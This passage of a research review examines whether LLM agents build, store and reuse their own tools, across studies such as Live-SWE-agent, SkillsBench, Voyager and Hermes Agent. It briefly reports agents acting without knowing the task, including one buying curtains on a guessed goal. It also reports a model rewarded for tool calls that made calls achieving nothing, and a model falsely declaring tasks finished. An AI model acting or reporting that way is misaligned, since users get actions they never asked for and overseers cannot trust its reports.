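Sonnet 4.5 ran through Claude Code, unlike the other models, so the scaffold may explain part of the gap. Still, its result is a good reason not to apply the 18.7% figure to the best models of late 2026. The researchers chose models on a fixed academic budget, and most are small or old. Several have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and none is a current flagship. The researchers argue that general capability does not predict how a model behaves without a task, which may be true within this group. But a newer and stronger Claude model worked on the levers in most of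 its runs, and today's flagships could well do the same.

### Agents told to choose a project

Other experiments push the agent to choose something to do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six frontier models of the time three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became the input to the next. The agent could store and search text in a memory that lasted through the run, and it could message a human operator. It had no files and no way to run code.

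In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project and developed it over several cycles. These seven included all three GPT-5 runs, all three o3 runs and one Grok 4 run. In four other runs, the agent devised experiments on its own thinking. In the remaining seven, including all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs, it mostly wrote about its own nature.

One o3 agent proposed an ant-colony search algorithm in which the simulated ants also leave a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It worked through some of the mathematics and wrote a Python simulation. Because it could not run the program, it traced the steps in text and found four bugs. A GPT-5 agent built a personal knowledge management system. This was the closest thing in the study to a general-purpose tool, since a good system for organising notes would help with almost any later project. Szeider mentions it only briefly and does not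 report whether it helped with anything else.

The set-up pushed agents to be active, which limits what these results can show about tool-building. Agents were told they could do what they wanted, but the prompt also included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore." The scaffold started a new cycle whenever the previous one ended, so an agent could not simply finish. Agents chose a project in seven of the 18 runs, but this share doesn't measure how often they would start one without pressure to do something.

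Second, the agents could not run code, so they had little reason to build software. A coding agent writes a parser because it can use it on the next log, but these agents could at best have stored the parser's text. Their memory was also the only material they had to work with, so a system for organising memories was an obvious thing to build. With a shell, the GPT-5 agent might have written programs instead. No agent in the 18 runs asked the operator for more capabilities. Even the o3 agent did not ask for a way to run its untested simulation.

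#### Projects that nobody needs

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that could run code and keep files. It used Qwen3-4B, a very small model. Its instructions were to propose its own task whenever the user gave none, solve it, and record what it had learned. The system prompt also encouraged it to be curious.

Over repeated runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs to test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to training data, where such exercises are common. The agent sometimes proposed the same task again in the next run because it hadn't recorded doing it, or had saved the result without the task. It didn't look through the files around it unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading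 them.

A leap-year checker accepts any year, so it is more general in form than a parser for one log. But the agent was doing a programming exercise and had no dates to check, so it had no use for the program. The report on these runs is purely qualitative, and a four-billion-parameter model is weak by current standards, so it would be more informative to test whether stronger models choose more useful projects.

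An informal experiment suggests that agents given no task may not build general-purpose tools. Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gave coding agents a clean computer and told them to decide for themselves what to do. Each agent worked through 42 rounds, starting each one with whatever the previous round had left. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list application. Ou restarted from an empty machine several times, and each agent chose the same project every time, though the programming language sometimes changed. Both are common demonstration projects, and neither would help the agent with its later work.

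The AI Village agents, which share a group chat, chose more practical projects when told to set their own goals. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes one such week in December 2025, when DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the village's activity and the agents completed an 11,000-word protocol for managing memory. Two Gemini agents spent the start of the week cataloguing supposed computer faults that were mostly their own errors. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a second week of free choice, in which agents built a dashboard of the health of the group's code repositories and a "Village History Analyzer". Claude Opus 4.5 used the analyser to help write more than 20 historical documents. Several agents also compiled a shared log of past events, with a validator to catch errors in new entries.

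If these accounts are right, the analyser was at least a task tool and the validator was shared infrastructure. That is further up the scale than anything in the other experiments without an assigned task. But the agents received strong cues. In the February message, they were asked to choose a project and urged "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". They also had colleagues to serve and almost a year of records to organise, either of which could make a tool worthwhile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies. The episodes show that recent agents can build infrastructure without being told what to build, but not how often they do so or how they would behave with a less insistent prompt.

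### Acting when the task is unreadable

Agents sometimes act even when they have no task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, its current situation and the available options. It had to reply with either an action or a question for the user.

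The moments came from three simulated environments, in which agents do household chores, carry out school science experiments or shop online. Five models each gave ten responses at each moment. GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking what the task was in 81.3% of its responses in the household environment, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shopping environment. The other four models also acted without a readable task in all three environments.

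Whether an agent acted depended largely on whether its situation suggested a next step. For example, if an agent has just picked up a telephone and reached a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe, even though the real task might be to put the telephone in a drawer. In the household environment, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the recent history suggested a concrete next step, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure.

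Some models noticed that the goal was unclear but carried on anyway. In one shopping example, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was not explicit. It then reasoned that the user presumably wanted grey curtains because it had already selected grey ones, and it bought them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this habit. An agent that learns from recorded runs can often predict the next action from the previous few, without checking the goal. To look for this effect, they fine-tuned seven open models on runs with complete task descriptions. As training went on, the models' attention to the words of the task generally fell, while their attention to the current situation rose. In most settings, when the researchers substituted a different task, later versions were more likely to repeat the recorded action even though it was now wrong. These results fit the explanation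 but do not establish it for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training the researchers did not observe. The format may also have inflated the action rates, since an agent could not choose to do nothing.

These results help explain why the agents in *Read and Ignore* were so passive. A folder of records contains problems but no half-finished action, so the only obvious next step is to open another file. The results also suggest that an agent in the middle of a job may continue with the method already in its history. If it has opened eleven emails by hand, it may open the twelfth by hand too, even if a short script would be quicker for the remaining fifty. The study did not test tool-building, so this is a conjecture.

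### What idleness can't tell us about tools

An agent that does nothing without a task may still build good tools when given one. The experiments in this section mostly concern how agents choose a goal, which is a different decision from how to achieve a given goal. An agent with access to a hospital's files may be right to wait for instructions, since nobody has asked it to alter them. Once a user assigns a job, the agent has permission to do what the job requires, which may well include writing a script.

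An agent also needs a reason to build a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its email script in *CUAWright* because it had to find many receipts for an expense claim. An idle agent has no repeated chore from which to learn that a tool would save time, and no way to judge which features a tool should have. Even the agent's task in *Read and Ignore* gave it little reason to build one, because it only had to write a single short summary.

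Building tools in free time also doesn't show that an agent will build them during assigned work. An agent that spends a free week building dashboards may make only the narrowest possible fix when a user reports a bug, because it is no longer invited to choose a project. To learn whether an agent would write a staffing checker during ordinary work, an experimenter could ask it to review the rosters of twelve wards, one after another, without mentioning tools. By the third or fourth ward, the agent would have a reason to write the checker, so not writing it would be some evidence that the agent doesn't build tools unasked.

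## How much does asking for tools change within a single task?

In the roster experiment, nobody would mention tools to the agent. Live-SWE-agent instead gives the agent a bug to fix and mentions tools after almost every step. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this setup with the same scaffold without the tool-making instructions. This looks like the right comparison for finding out what asking changes, but the figure for the agents that weren't asked to make tools is doubtful.

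### The instructions

Live-SWE-agent is a small modification of mini-SWE-agent, the shell-only scaffold of about 100 lines of code used in RepoReuse. The agent issues one command at a time until it submits its changes or reaches a limit of 250 steps or $3.

Xia and colleagues changed two pieces of text. They added a section on tool-making to the initial prompt, with these elements:

- permission to create Python tools that help with the work;
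- a requirement that each tool run from the command line and print informative output or error messages;
- an order that the agent "should at least create a simple edit tool";
- a remark that a tool "does not need to be general", with advice to think about the current task;
- a worked example in which an agent saves a script and then runs it.

They also changed the message that follows each command. It is now a prompt to reflect on the steps so far and decide whether any tool would help with the current task, with a note that having shell commands is no reason to avoid making tools. If the output exceeds 10,000 characters, the agent instead gets a warning with suggestions for shortening it, such as creating a tool to view fewer lines.

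These texts combine an order, an invitation, a worked example and a constant reminder, which are the four strongest kinds of cue. They also steer the agent away from general-purpose tools, so a narrow script written under these instructions is weak evidence of what the agent would prefer to build.

### The tools that agents made

Some of the tools were general anyway. One agent wrote a search program that takes a pattern and, optionally, a folder, a file type and the number of surrounding lines to show. It skips hidden folders and folders of installed packages, and it prints at most 20 matches so the output doesn't fill the model's context. Nothing in the program refers to the bug, and it would work in most software projects. It adds little to the shell, though, since one long command with the standard search program grep does much the same.

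An edit tool from another run has a clearer advantage, because it warns the agent when the text to be replaced isn't in the file. The usual shell command for this job, sed, reports success even if it has changed nothing, so an agent can wrongly believe it has fixed the bug.

Other tools were specific to one issue. An agent working on Open Library, a project for cataloguing books, wrote a program that reads a file in MARC, a library catalogue format, and prints the language-related fields in readable form. The agent could then inspect the project's test files, some of them binary, to understand the bug and judge possible fixes. The program loads Open Library's MARC parser, so it would not run in an unrelated project.

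The search program is general-purpose by design, but the agent could use it only within one task. Unlike self-improving agents that carry changes forward, Live-SWE-agent discards everything when a task ends, so the next agent has to write its own edit and search tools. Xia and colleagues compared the text of the tools and found clusters of editors, viewers and search programs that varied somewhat from task to task. The agents kept rebuilding roughly the same few tools, which is a good reason to save a tool for later tasks.

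### The effect on bug fixing

The researchers tested the two changes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified. The 95% intervals below are calculated from their results.

| Set-up | Problems solved | 95% interval | Tools per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mini-SWE-agent | 31 of 50 (62%) | 48–74% | 0.00 |
| With the new initial prompt | 32 of 50 (64%) | 50–76% | 2.92 |
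| With the new prompt and the repeated question | 38 of 50 (76%) | 63–86% | 3.28 |

With only 50 problems, each one is worth two percentage points. If we treat the first and last rows as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.091

and the 95% interval for the 14-point gain runs from about −4 to +32 points.

This is too pessimistic, because all three set-ups attempted the same problems. That allows a paired test, which considers only the problems that one set-up solved and the other did not. The full version of Live-SWE-agent solved seven more problems than the plain scaffold. If it solved eight that the plain scaffold missed and missed one that the plain scaffold solved, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the split was nine to two, the figure would be about 7%. The paper does not report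 the split, so the gain could fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold.

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the message after each step. The net gain is six problems, which would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the agent still solved every problem it had solved without the repeated question.

The full benchmark gives a better estimate. On all 500 problems, Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.4% with Live-SWE-agent (in a run its project page dates to 15 November 2025) and 70.6% with mini-SWE-agent. This 24-problem difference would be statistically significant in a paired test unless the two runs had different outcomes on about 150 or more problems, which seems unlikely. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained between 3.2 and 3.4 points. The researchers reused existing baseline results where they could, so the runs may differ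 in more than the prompt. Still, a gain of three to five points is much more credible than one of 14. For Sonnet 4.5, the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68.

It is less clear that the tools produced the gain. In the small test, the repeated question raised the solve rate by 12 points but added only 0.36 tools per task. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tools does not necessarily track performance, and suggest that the question leads the agent to build tools better suited to the issue. That may be right, but the question also prompts the agent to reflect on its earlier steps, which could help it fix bugs whether or not it builds anything. Prompting the agent to reflect without mentioning tools would have separated the effect of reflection from the effect of the tools.

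*Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), a study of agents that repair security flaws, includes the same tool-making prompt in its appendix. It concludes that tool-making mainly improves efficiency, and that learning from earlier repairs does more to raise the best performance an agent can reach.

### The baseline's zero

The 0.00 in the first row matters most for the question of unprompted building, but its meaning depends on how the researchers got it. If they searched the plain agent's 50 runs for tools and found none, the study is direct evidence that Sonnet 4.5 builds no tools until asked, and that a page of instructions is enough to get about three per task. But if they entered zero because the plain scaffold has no tool-making feature, they did not measure unprompted building.

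A literal count of zero for the plain agent is very hard to believe, because the paper defines a custom tool as "a script that can be executed in the environment". The prompt recommends that the agent write a script to reproduce the bug and run it again after the fix. The plain agent almost certainly received this advice too, since most of the prompt comes from mini-SWE-agent and the advice is unrelated to the added section on tools. If the agent had saved such a script in just one of the 50 runs, the average would have been 0.02.

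Other studies also make a literal zero unlikely. Hu and colleagues saw agents save scripts to files in the same scaffold. The agent in *CUAWright* did so in most of its tasks, though it used a newer model and did desktop work.

The zero was probably assumed rather than counted, because the paper states no counting rule and describes the first row simply as Live-SWE-agent with its tool-making ability removed. It could be a real count if the researchers used a narrower rule than their definition and excluded reproduction scripts. They may have done so, since they sort the tools into editors, viewers, search programs and others, and never mention reproduction scripts, which would probably have been among the most common files if every script counted. Under that narrower rule, the zero would mean that Sonnet 4.5 never wrote itself an editor or a search program in 50 attempts, which is quite plausible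 and would support the claim.

In the study, agents told to make tools make about three per task. The prompt specifically requires an edit tool, so if the agent complied every time, it chose to make about two others. We can't subtract the plain agent's tools from these figures until someone counts them by the same rule.

### Instructions that made agents worse

The instructions hurt the weakest model most. GPT-5-Nano solved 22 of the 50 problems (44%) with the plain scaffold and seven (14%) with Live-SWE-agent. The drop is about three and a half standard errors, a much firmer result than Sonnet 4.5's gain on the same problems. After reading the runs, Xia and colleagues concluded that GPT-5-Nano did not understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop.

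They also suggest that stronger models benefit more. GPT-5 rose from 60% to 68%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 46% to 50%. The pattern is plausible, but most of these changes amount to a few problems. GPT-5-mini solved one fewer problem in this sample but gained 3.2 points on the full benchmark, so small differences in this sample are unreliable. These models are all old now, and today's small models might cope with the same instructions.

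Capable models can also do worse if they have to write their aids before starting the work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skills, which are folders of written instructions that may also contain scripts. In one condition, the agent wrote skills for the task, then tried to solve it with only those skills. The benchmark has 87 tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills supplied by people |
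|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues identified three causes from the records of the runs: the agents never found some of the skills while solving the task, writing skills took the place of some work on the task, and some skills contained errors stated with confidence. Skills supplied by people improved the results a great deal, so the agents' difficulty was partly a lack of good written help, which they could not produce for themselves in advance.

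*OpenSkill* (2026) tested a related instruction that tells the agent to plan and write one to three skills in a structured sequence of steps before it begins the task. The pass rate was 30.7%, about the same as without skills. This result is milder than the one in *SkillsBench*, but it doesn't support requiring such preparation either.

Skills are mostly prose, so these experiments can't show how an agent would do with a program written in advance. But they fit an argument that Xia and colleagues make for building tools during the work. The agent that wrote the MARC reader could not have known it would need one until it investigated the bug.

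A scaffold could wait for signs that an agent needs a tool before it mentions tools. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a pilot in which software watches an agent fix bugs and intervenes with short written prompts. The software looks for short sequences of actions that the agent repeats, since these might be worth turning into tools. It detected fewer than five candidates in total, and the agents created no custom tools. The pilot therefore hardly tested whether agents follow a suggestion to build a tool, because there was almost never a reason to suggest it.

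Repetition worth automating was hard to recognise. An agent may open a file, edit it and run a test many times while fixing a bug, but each round can serve a different purpose, so a program that replayed the sequence would be useless. Badly timed prompts also delayed work. In one case, the testing program pytest was missing, and an agent that received no prompts installed it. The agent that received prompts first tried to write alternative code, and returned to the installation only after further failures.

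Office work offers more repetition than bug fixing, but inviting agents to make tools did not clearly improve results there. *Is Bash All You Need?* found no detectable average gain in score over plain shell access on tasks where agents invoked their own tools, on either of two benchmarks. Calls to reused tools succeeded about as often as newly written commands with Claude Opus 4.8, and less often with GPT-5.5. The agents did build and use tools, so the lack of improvement can't be explained by agents ignoring the invitation.

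### Tools built in advance and left unused

In Alessio's trial of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, published in the newsletter Latent Space, the models built tools on request and then reported not using them. He asked for two of the tools himself: a task manager to coordinate several copies of an agent, and a plan for extracting and enforcing a project's coding standards. The models chose the rest after seeing a description of some freelance programming tasks.

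GPT-5 produced small command-line utilities, including a search program, a map of the code, a check that the necessary software was installed and a program that reruns tests to find unreliable ones. Opus 4 built ten larger tools, among them a security auditor and a program for evaluating freelancers' proposals. Most of these tools were designed to be general-purpose, and Alessio thought GPT-5 in particular was very good at building them.

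Alessio estimated that rewriting his podcast application would have taken him four to five hours. Both models almost completed the job on the first attempt, with some help on Python packages. According to their own reports, the new tools did not help. They then suggested and built more aids before he gave them the same job again.

The second round is more informative because the models now had information about what the job involved. GPT-5 had had trouble with RabbitMQ, a program that passes messages between parts of an application, and had built a tool to manage it. When RabbitMQ was not running in the second round, GPT-5 did not use the tool. Its stated reasons were that fixing such failures directly was faster and that the job had involved no changes across the whole project. Alessio points out that the job was a complete rewrite, which is such a change.

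The claim about speed may still be true. A model that already knows the commands for starting RabbitMQ gains little from a wrapper around them, and it has to remember the wrapper and read its instructions. Alessio took Opus 4's answer to mean that it had built the tools from knowledge it already had, so doing the work directly was easier. He also wondered whether the job was too easy for the tools to matter.

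The contrast with Live-SWE-agent may come largely from timing. An agent that writes a MARC reader during a bug fix already has a file it can't read, while GPT-5 wrote most of its utilities for work it had only seen described. The RabbitMQ tool doesn't fit this explanation, though, because GPT-5 had already run into the problem the tool was supposed to solve.

The agents also started with different tools. Live-SWE-agent starts with a bare shell, so an editor with proper error messages gives it something it lacked. In Alessio's trial, Claude Code had access to the new task manager but made its initial plan with its built-in to-do list. An agent has no reason to switch to a tool that duplicates a familiar feature unless the new tool is noticeably better.

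### Ready-made tools that agents ignore

Agents also neglect tools that someone else has built. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two small vision models 309 desktop tasks and a collection of 120 tools for common applications. Both models were eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, but only one was trained to reason in writing before acting. At each step, the agent could use the mouse and keyboard or call one of up to 18 tools listed in its prompt. For example, it could set a spreadsheet cell to 100 with one call instead of clicking on the cell and typing.

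Neither model called a tool in most tasks where one could help, even though the agents did not have to invent the tools, write them or remember them from an earlier session. The reasoning model called a tool in 55 of these 230 tasks (23.9%), and the other model did so in 13.9%. For the media player VLC, tools applied to 16 of the 17 tasks, but neither model called one.

Having the tools available raised the reasoning model's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% but lowered the other model's from 25.4% to 19.5%. That model sometimes called tools that did not exist, and it more often declared a task finished when it wasn't.

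Fan and colleagues then trained the reasoning model with a bonus for successful tool calls. Its use of tools in spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but it did no better on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Many of the calls ran without error but achieved nothing. The model called a find-and-replace tool 23 times with patterns that never worked as intended, and the tool returned a success message even when it had replaced no text. Adding documentation for the tools to the prompt, without training, also increased tool use but didn't change accuracy.

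Larger models also use tools at a low rate. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same collection of tools in which even strong models called them in only 36.3% of tasks. When an agent doesn't use the tools it built, as happened with GPT-5, the cause may therefore be a general tendency to leave unfamiliar tools unused. If so, counting the tools that agents build on request will overstate how many get used.

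## What makes agents keep tools for later tasks?

Agents often don't use the tools listed in their prompt, and they are even less likely to use one from last month. Some scaffolds, though not Live-SWE-agent, therefore keep a skill library, which stores programs or written procedures and makes them available to the agent in later tasks.

Suppose an agent has written a parser to find out why a data import failed. The parser will help with another failure next month only if it gets through seven steps:

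- Trigger: something leads the agent to write a parser instead of searching the log by hand.
- Test: someone checks that the parser works, ideally on other logs too.
- Storage: the agent or the scaffold saves it somewhere that outlasts the session.
- Description: a short text explains what it does.
- Retrieval: next month's agent comes across the description and decides to run the parser.
- Repair: someone fixes the parser when the log format changes.
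- Removal: someone deletes it once it is obsolete or a better one exists.

A scaffold's designer can fix each step in advance or leave it to the model. Only the steps left to the model can show whether it takes initiative.

### Voyager and DynaSaur

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. GPT-4 proposes each task and writes a program for it. The prompt includes the instruction to "make it generic and reusable" because later functions will build on it. The scaffold runs the program and reports any errors, and a separate GPT-4 instance checks whether the task is complete. If the checker approves, the scaffold saves the program and GPT-3.5 writes a description of it. After four failed rounds, the scaffold moves on to another task. For each new task, the scaffold adds the five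 most relevant saved programs to the prompt. The model therefore chooses tasks and writes code, but it never decides whether to save a program or look for one. The design has no step for repairing or removing saved programs.

Voyager's library of programs mainly made the agent faster. In a new world with an empty inventory, Voyager completed four unfamiliar crafting tasks in all 12 trials, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 trials but averaged 26 to 36 rounds. The programs were also somewhat useful to an agent that hadn't written them: AutoGPT failed all 12 trials alone but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. However, Minecraft suits a library unusually well because players need stone tools to mine iron and iron tools to mine diamonds, so programs for early items are bound to be useful again.

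*DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions that require browsing the web or reading files. The agent acts by writing Python, and the scaffold stores every new function it defines without testing it separately. The model must describe each function in one line, and it can choose when to search the library for the ten closest matches.

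With GPT-4o and a set of human-made tools, the agent answered 41.8% of the validation questions with the library and 38.8% without it. Without the human-made tools, those figures fell to 23.0% and 21.8%. The validation set has 165 questions, so the library added five correct answers when the agent had the human-made tools and two when it didn't, which could easily be chance. The human-made tools added almost 19 points when the agent had the library.

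Nguyen and colleagues report that the prompt explicitly asked for general functions, but the agent wrote ones that were too specific and seldom reused them. They suspect that GAIA's questions are too varied for reuse and propose a stream of similar tasks instead. If they are right, telling an agent to write general code does little unless later tasks resemble earlier ones.

### A ticket for each missing tool

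*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* describes a system from 2026 that builds a library while it answers questions about mathematics, science and images. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. The process works like this:

1. The model reasons about the question and calls tools. If a tool exists, the scaffold runs it.
2. If the model asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the scaffold issues a creation ticket, which summarises the context and the sub-problem.
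3. In a separate loop, the model writes the tool and a test script. The scaffold runs the tests, and another model reviews the code. The loop repeats until the tests pass and the reviewer approves.
4. The scaffold stores the tool with its instructions, software requirements and test results, and the model returns to the question.
5. A later pass, which runs when no question is waiting, merges similar tools, deletes duplicates, and drops tools that agents rarely use or that often fail.

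The model has more control over when tool creation starts here than in Voyager, because no ticket exists until it requests a missing tool, but the scaffold imposes every later step. The prompt in the paper's appendix instructs the model to call tools as needed and does not mention creating them. However, the prompt also has a slot for further tool instructions, which may well mention tickets, so we can't treat these tools as unprompted.

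On 959 questions, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 60.2% without tools and 83.2% with the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.4% to 73.4%. The researchers selected questions that call for tools, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

The library contained 207 tools. Agents used 93.1% of them at least once on the test questions and 77.1% at least ten times, whereas LEGO-Prover had almost no reuse. The tools do common calculations in areas such as algebra, geometry and statistics, and the library was first built using a large collection of question-and-answer pairs, so many test questions presumably needed the same operations.

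The paper also gives results for partial versions of the system with Qwen:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.2% |
| With the build loop but no reviewer | 69.1% |
| With the reviewer | 77.3% |
| With merging and pruning as well | 83.2% |

The 69.1% figure is suspicious because its row may repeat the results of CRAFT, an earlier tool-making method. The row's averages for mathematics, science and the whole benchmark are identical to those reported for CRAFT elsewhere in the paper. The printed averages for general questions differ, but recalculating CRAFT's from its three component scores makes them match. If the row is CRAFT's, it isn't evidence of what the reviewer contributed. The 5.9-point gain from merging and pruning doesn't have this problem. The researchers explain that gain by saying that redundant tools make the right one harder to find.

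It remains unclear whether a stored tool works better than a new script. A version that could run code but kept nothing scored only 49.2%, below the model alone. In science it scored 30.4%, while Qwen without tools scored 78.8%. It seems unlikely that access to a code interpreter would lower scores this much, so this version is a poor control. The paper also doesn't report token use or spending, so we can't estimate how many times a tool must be used before it saves more than it took to build.

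### Compiling a procedure into tools

Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) report costs in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*. Their agent handles alarms at the outbound dock of an Amazon fulfilment centre, for instance when a blocked conveyor leaves robots idle. It follows a written procedure, a decision tree with 44 checks, such as whether an error rate exceeds a threshold. In the original system, a second agent wrote new code for each check, typically using 10 to 20 model calls, even though the procedure and the data interface stayed the same.

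The new system turns each check into a tool before deployment. First, an agent performs the check on three past cases with known answers and records its code, the format of the data and whether it was right. A tool-making model then uses the procedure and these records to write a function. The pipeline runs the function on all the labelled training cases for that check. If the function gets any wrong, a model diagnoses the errors and the tool-making model rewrites the function, for up to three rounds. The pipeline keeps the version with the highest pass rate.

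Kujanpää and colleagues count a tool as successful only if it gives the right answer in every one of 100 to 200 new cases. With GLM-4.7 as the tool-maker, the success rate was 75.7% when the model had only the written procedure. It rose to 84.9% with the records, 89.3% with the repair loop, and 94.5% with both. The much weaker GLM-4.7 Flash reached only 65.8% with both, so the records and repair loop didn't make up for using a weaker model.

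The finished tools made the alarm agent faster and more accurate:

| Measure | Agent writes code | Agent calls tools |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per alarm, Qwen3 32B (relative) | 100 | 58 |
| Output tokens per alarm, Qwen3 32B | 14,998 | 6,225 |
| Errors on 1,500 past alarms, Qwen3 32B | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors on 1,500 past alarms, GLM-4.5-Air | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Because the tools return short answers, the main agent can call them directly, without the second agent. In a controlled comparison, calling them directly cut the median time by a further 62%.

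Building the library took 800,000 tokens. Each alarm then needs 8,773 fewer output tokens, so if all tokens count equally, about 91 alarms save as many tokens as the library took to build. The agent has since used the tools on more than 5,000 alarms. This estimate leaves out considerable human work. Experts specified the logic behind the correct answers, and people review each new version. A variant that needed no labelled cases came within three percentage points of the full system, so some of that work may be avoidable.

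The system also handles repair, which Voyager and DynaSaur do not. A monitoring agent checks the logs of tool calls for odd patterns. It detected, for example, an unannounced switch from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75) in one data source. The pipeline can then produce a corrected version of the tool, which goes into service after it passes the tests and a manual review. An agent that writes new code each time might have adapted to the change without anyone noticing.

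These tools are shared infrastructure, since a production agent depends on them and two different models can use the same library. Language models wrote and tested the tools, but people decided that each check should have its own tool. Kujanpää and colleagues noticed that the second agent kept writing the same code, so the models did not have to notice this themselves.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

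Ren and colleagues divide self-improving agents into those that change the model's weights and those that change the scaffold. SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine are coding agents that edit the code of their own scaffolds, and benchmark results guide which versions to develop further. The designers supply the goal and the measure of success, but the model has a choice about what to change. If it writes a better file editor, it was told to improve itself but chose, at least partly on its own, to do so by writing an editor.

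The editor would also outlast the task, because it would become part of the scaffold that later versions start from. If the editor is among its standard actions, the next version doesn't have to search a folder for it, which makes retrieval much easier than in a library.

The hard part is deciding which changes to keep. The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the change would help. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, according to Ren and colleagues. The newer coding agents make much of this decision using a benchmark, which can favour tools that help only with its own problems.

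Scores from different systems of this kind are comparable only if the systems use the same base model. When Li and colleagues ran 15 models in the OpenHands scaffold without added skills, pass rates ranged from 16.0% to 51.5%, so swapping the model could produce a gain that looks like the result of better tools. The fairest measure is the difference in score between an agent's first and last scaffolds with the model unchanged, and it should include the cost of every version the agent tried and rejected.

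### Skills that agents write for themselves

In *SkillsBench*, agents did worse with agent-written skills than with no skills. The prompt told one agent to write skills without solving the task, and a new agent with a fresh context then received them. This condition therefore tests what agents can write on request.

In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the new agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills. In both audited runs of a task about a 3D scan, the agent did use them. The skill listed the file's measurements as millimetres and included a script that converted them. The agent relied on the script both times and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The skill that people had written for this task included a warning against assuming millimetres. In another task, an agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill but left it in a temporary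 folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the answer was delivered.

One of the rare successes was misleading because an agent's skill for repairing an unstable web page listed the faulty parts that the next agent would have to fix. This helped a great deal, but it amounted to giving the next agent the answer, and the skill would be of little use for another page.

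Other results on the same benchmark are less negative. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version of *SkillsBench* in which self-written skills lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent passed 45.5% of the tests without skills, 42.9% with skills it had written, 56.4% with skills written by people, and 60.7% with skills that had gone through an automatic improvement process. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), where the scaffold evaluates and manages the skills its agent creates, the agent scored 53.4% with those skills and 59.7% with human-written ones. The models and scaffolds differ, so the absolute scores are not comparable between papers. But the results suggest that agents can write helpful skills when the scaffold makes them test and revise their first drafts.

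*SkillsBench* also gives a skill little chance to save more work than it took to write, because the new agent faces the same task that the skill was written for. A log parser that is barely worth writing for one failure may well be worth writing if it can be used on twenty. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment work, is stricter because the agent must write a skill, reload it and solve the original task within 12 turns. The skills usually brought no improvement. The paper notes that they might still help if the agent could keep, test and correct them over many tasks, but it did not examine this.

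### Hermes Agent and the reminder to save

Hermes Agent, a scaffold from Nous Research described in *Continual-ARC* (2026), is designed for that longer period. After any turn with ten or more rounds of tool use, the scaffold starts a background review in which the model decides what skills and notes are worth writing. An index of the skills appears in the system prompt of every later session, with an instruction that the agent must load any skill that matches its task.

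Models differ in how they respond to the review. In *MerchantBench* (2026), eight models each ran a simulated online shop three times in Hermes. They created a skill in 17 of the 24 runs and later used 17 of the 18 skills they created. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a guide to running the shop in each of its three runs, revised it 7 to 15 times, and used it 10 to 17 times. Claude Opus 4.8 created no skills. Three runs per model are few, but the contrast shows that the review doesn't always lead a model to save a skill. Opus 4.8 does build tools in other settings, and it created more of them than GPT-5.5 in one of the office-work experiments in *Is Bash All You Need?*. How likely a model is to save its work evidently depends on the scaffold and the task.

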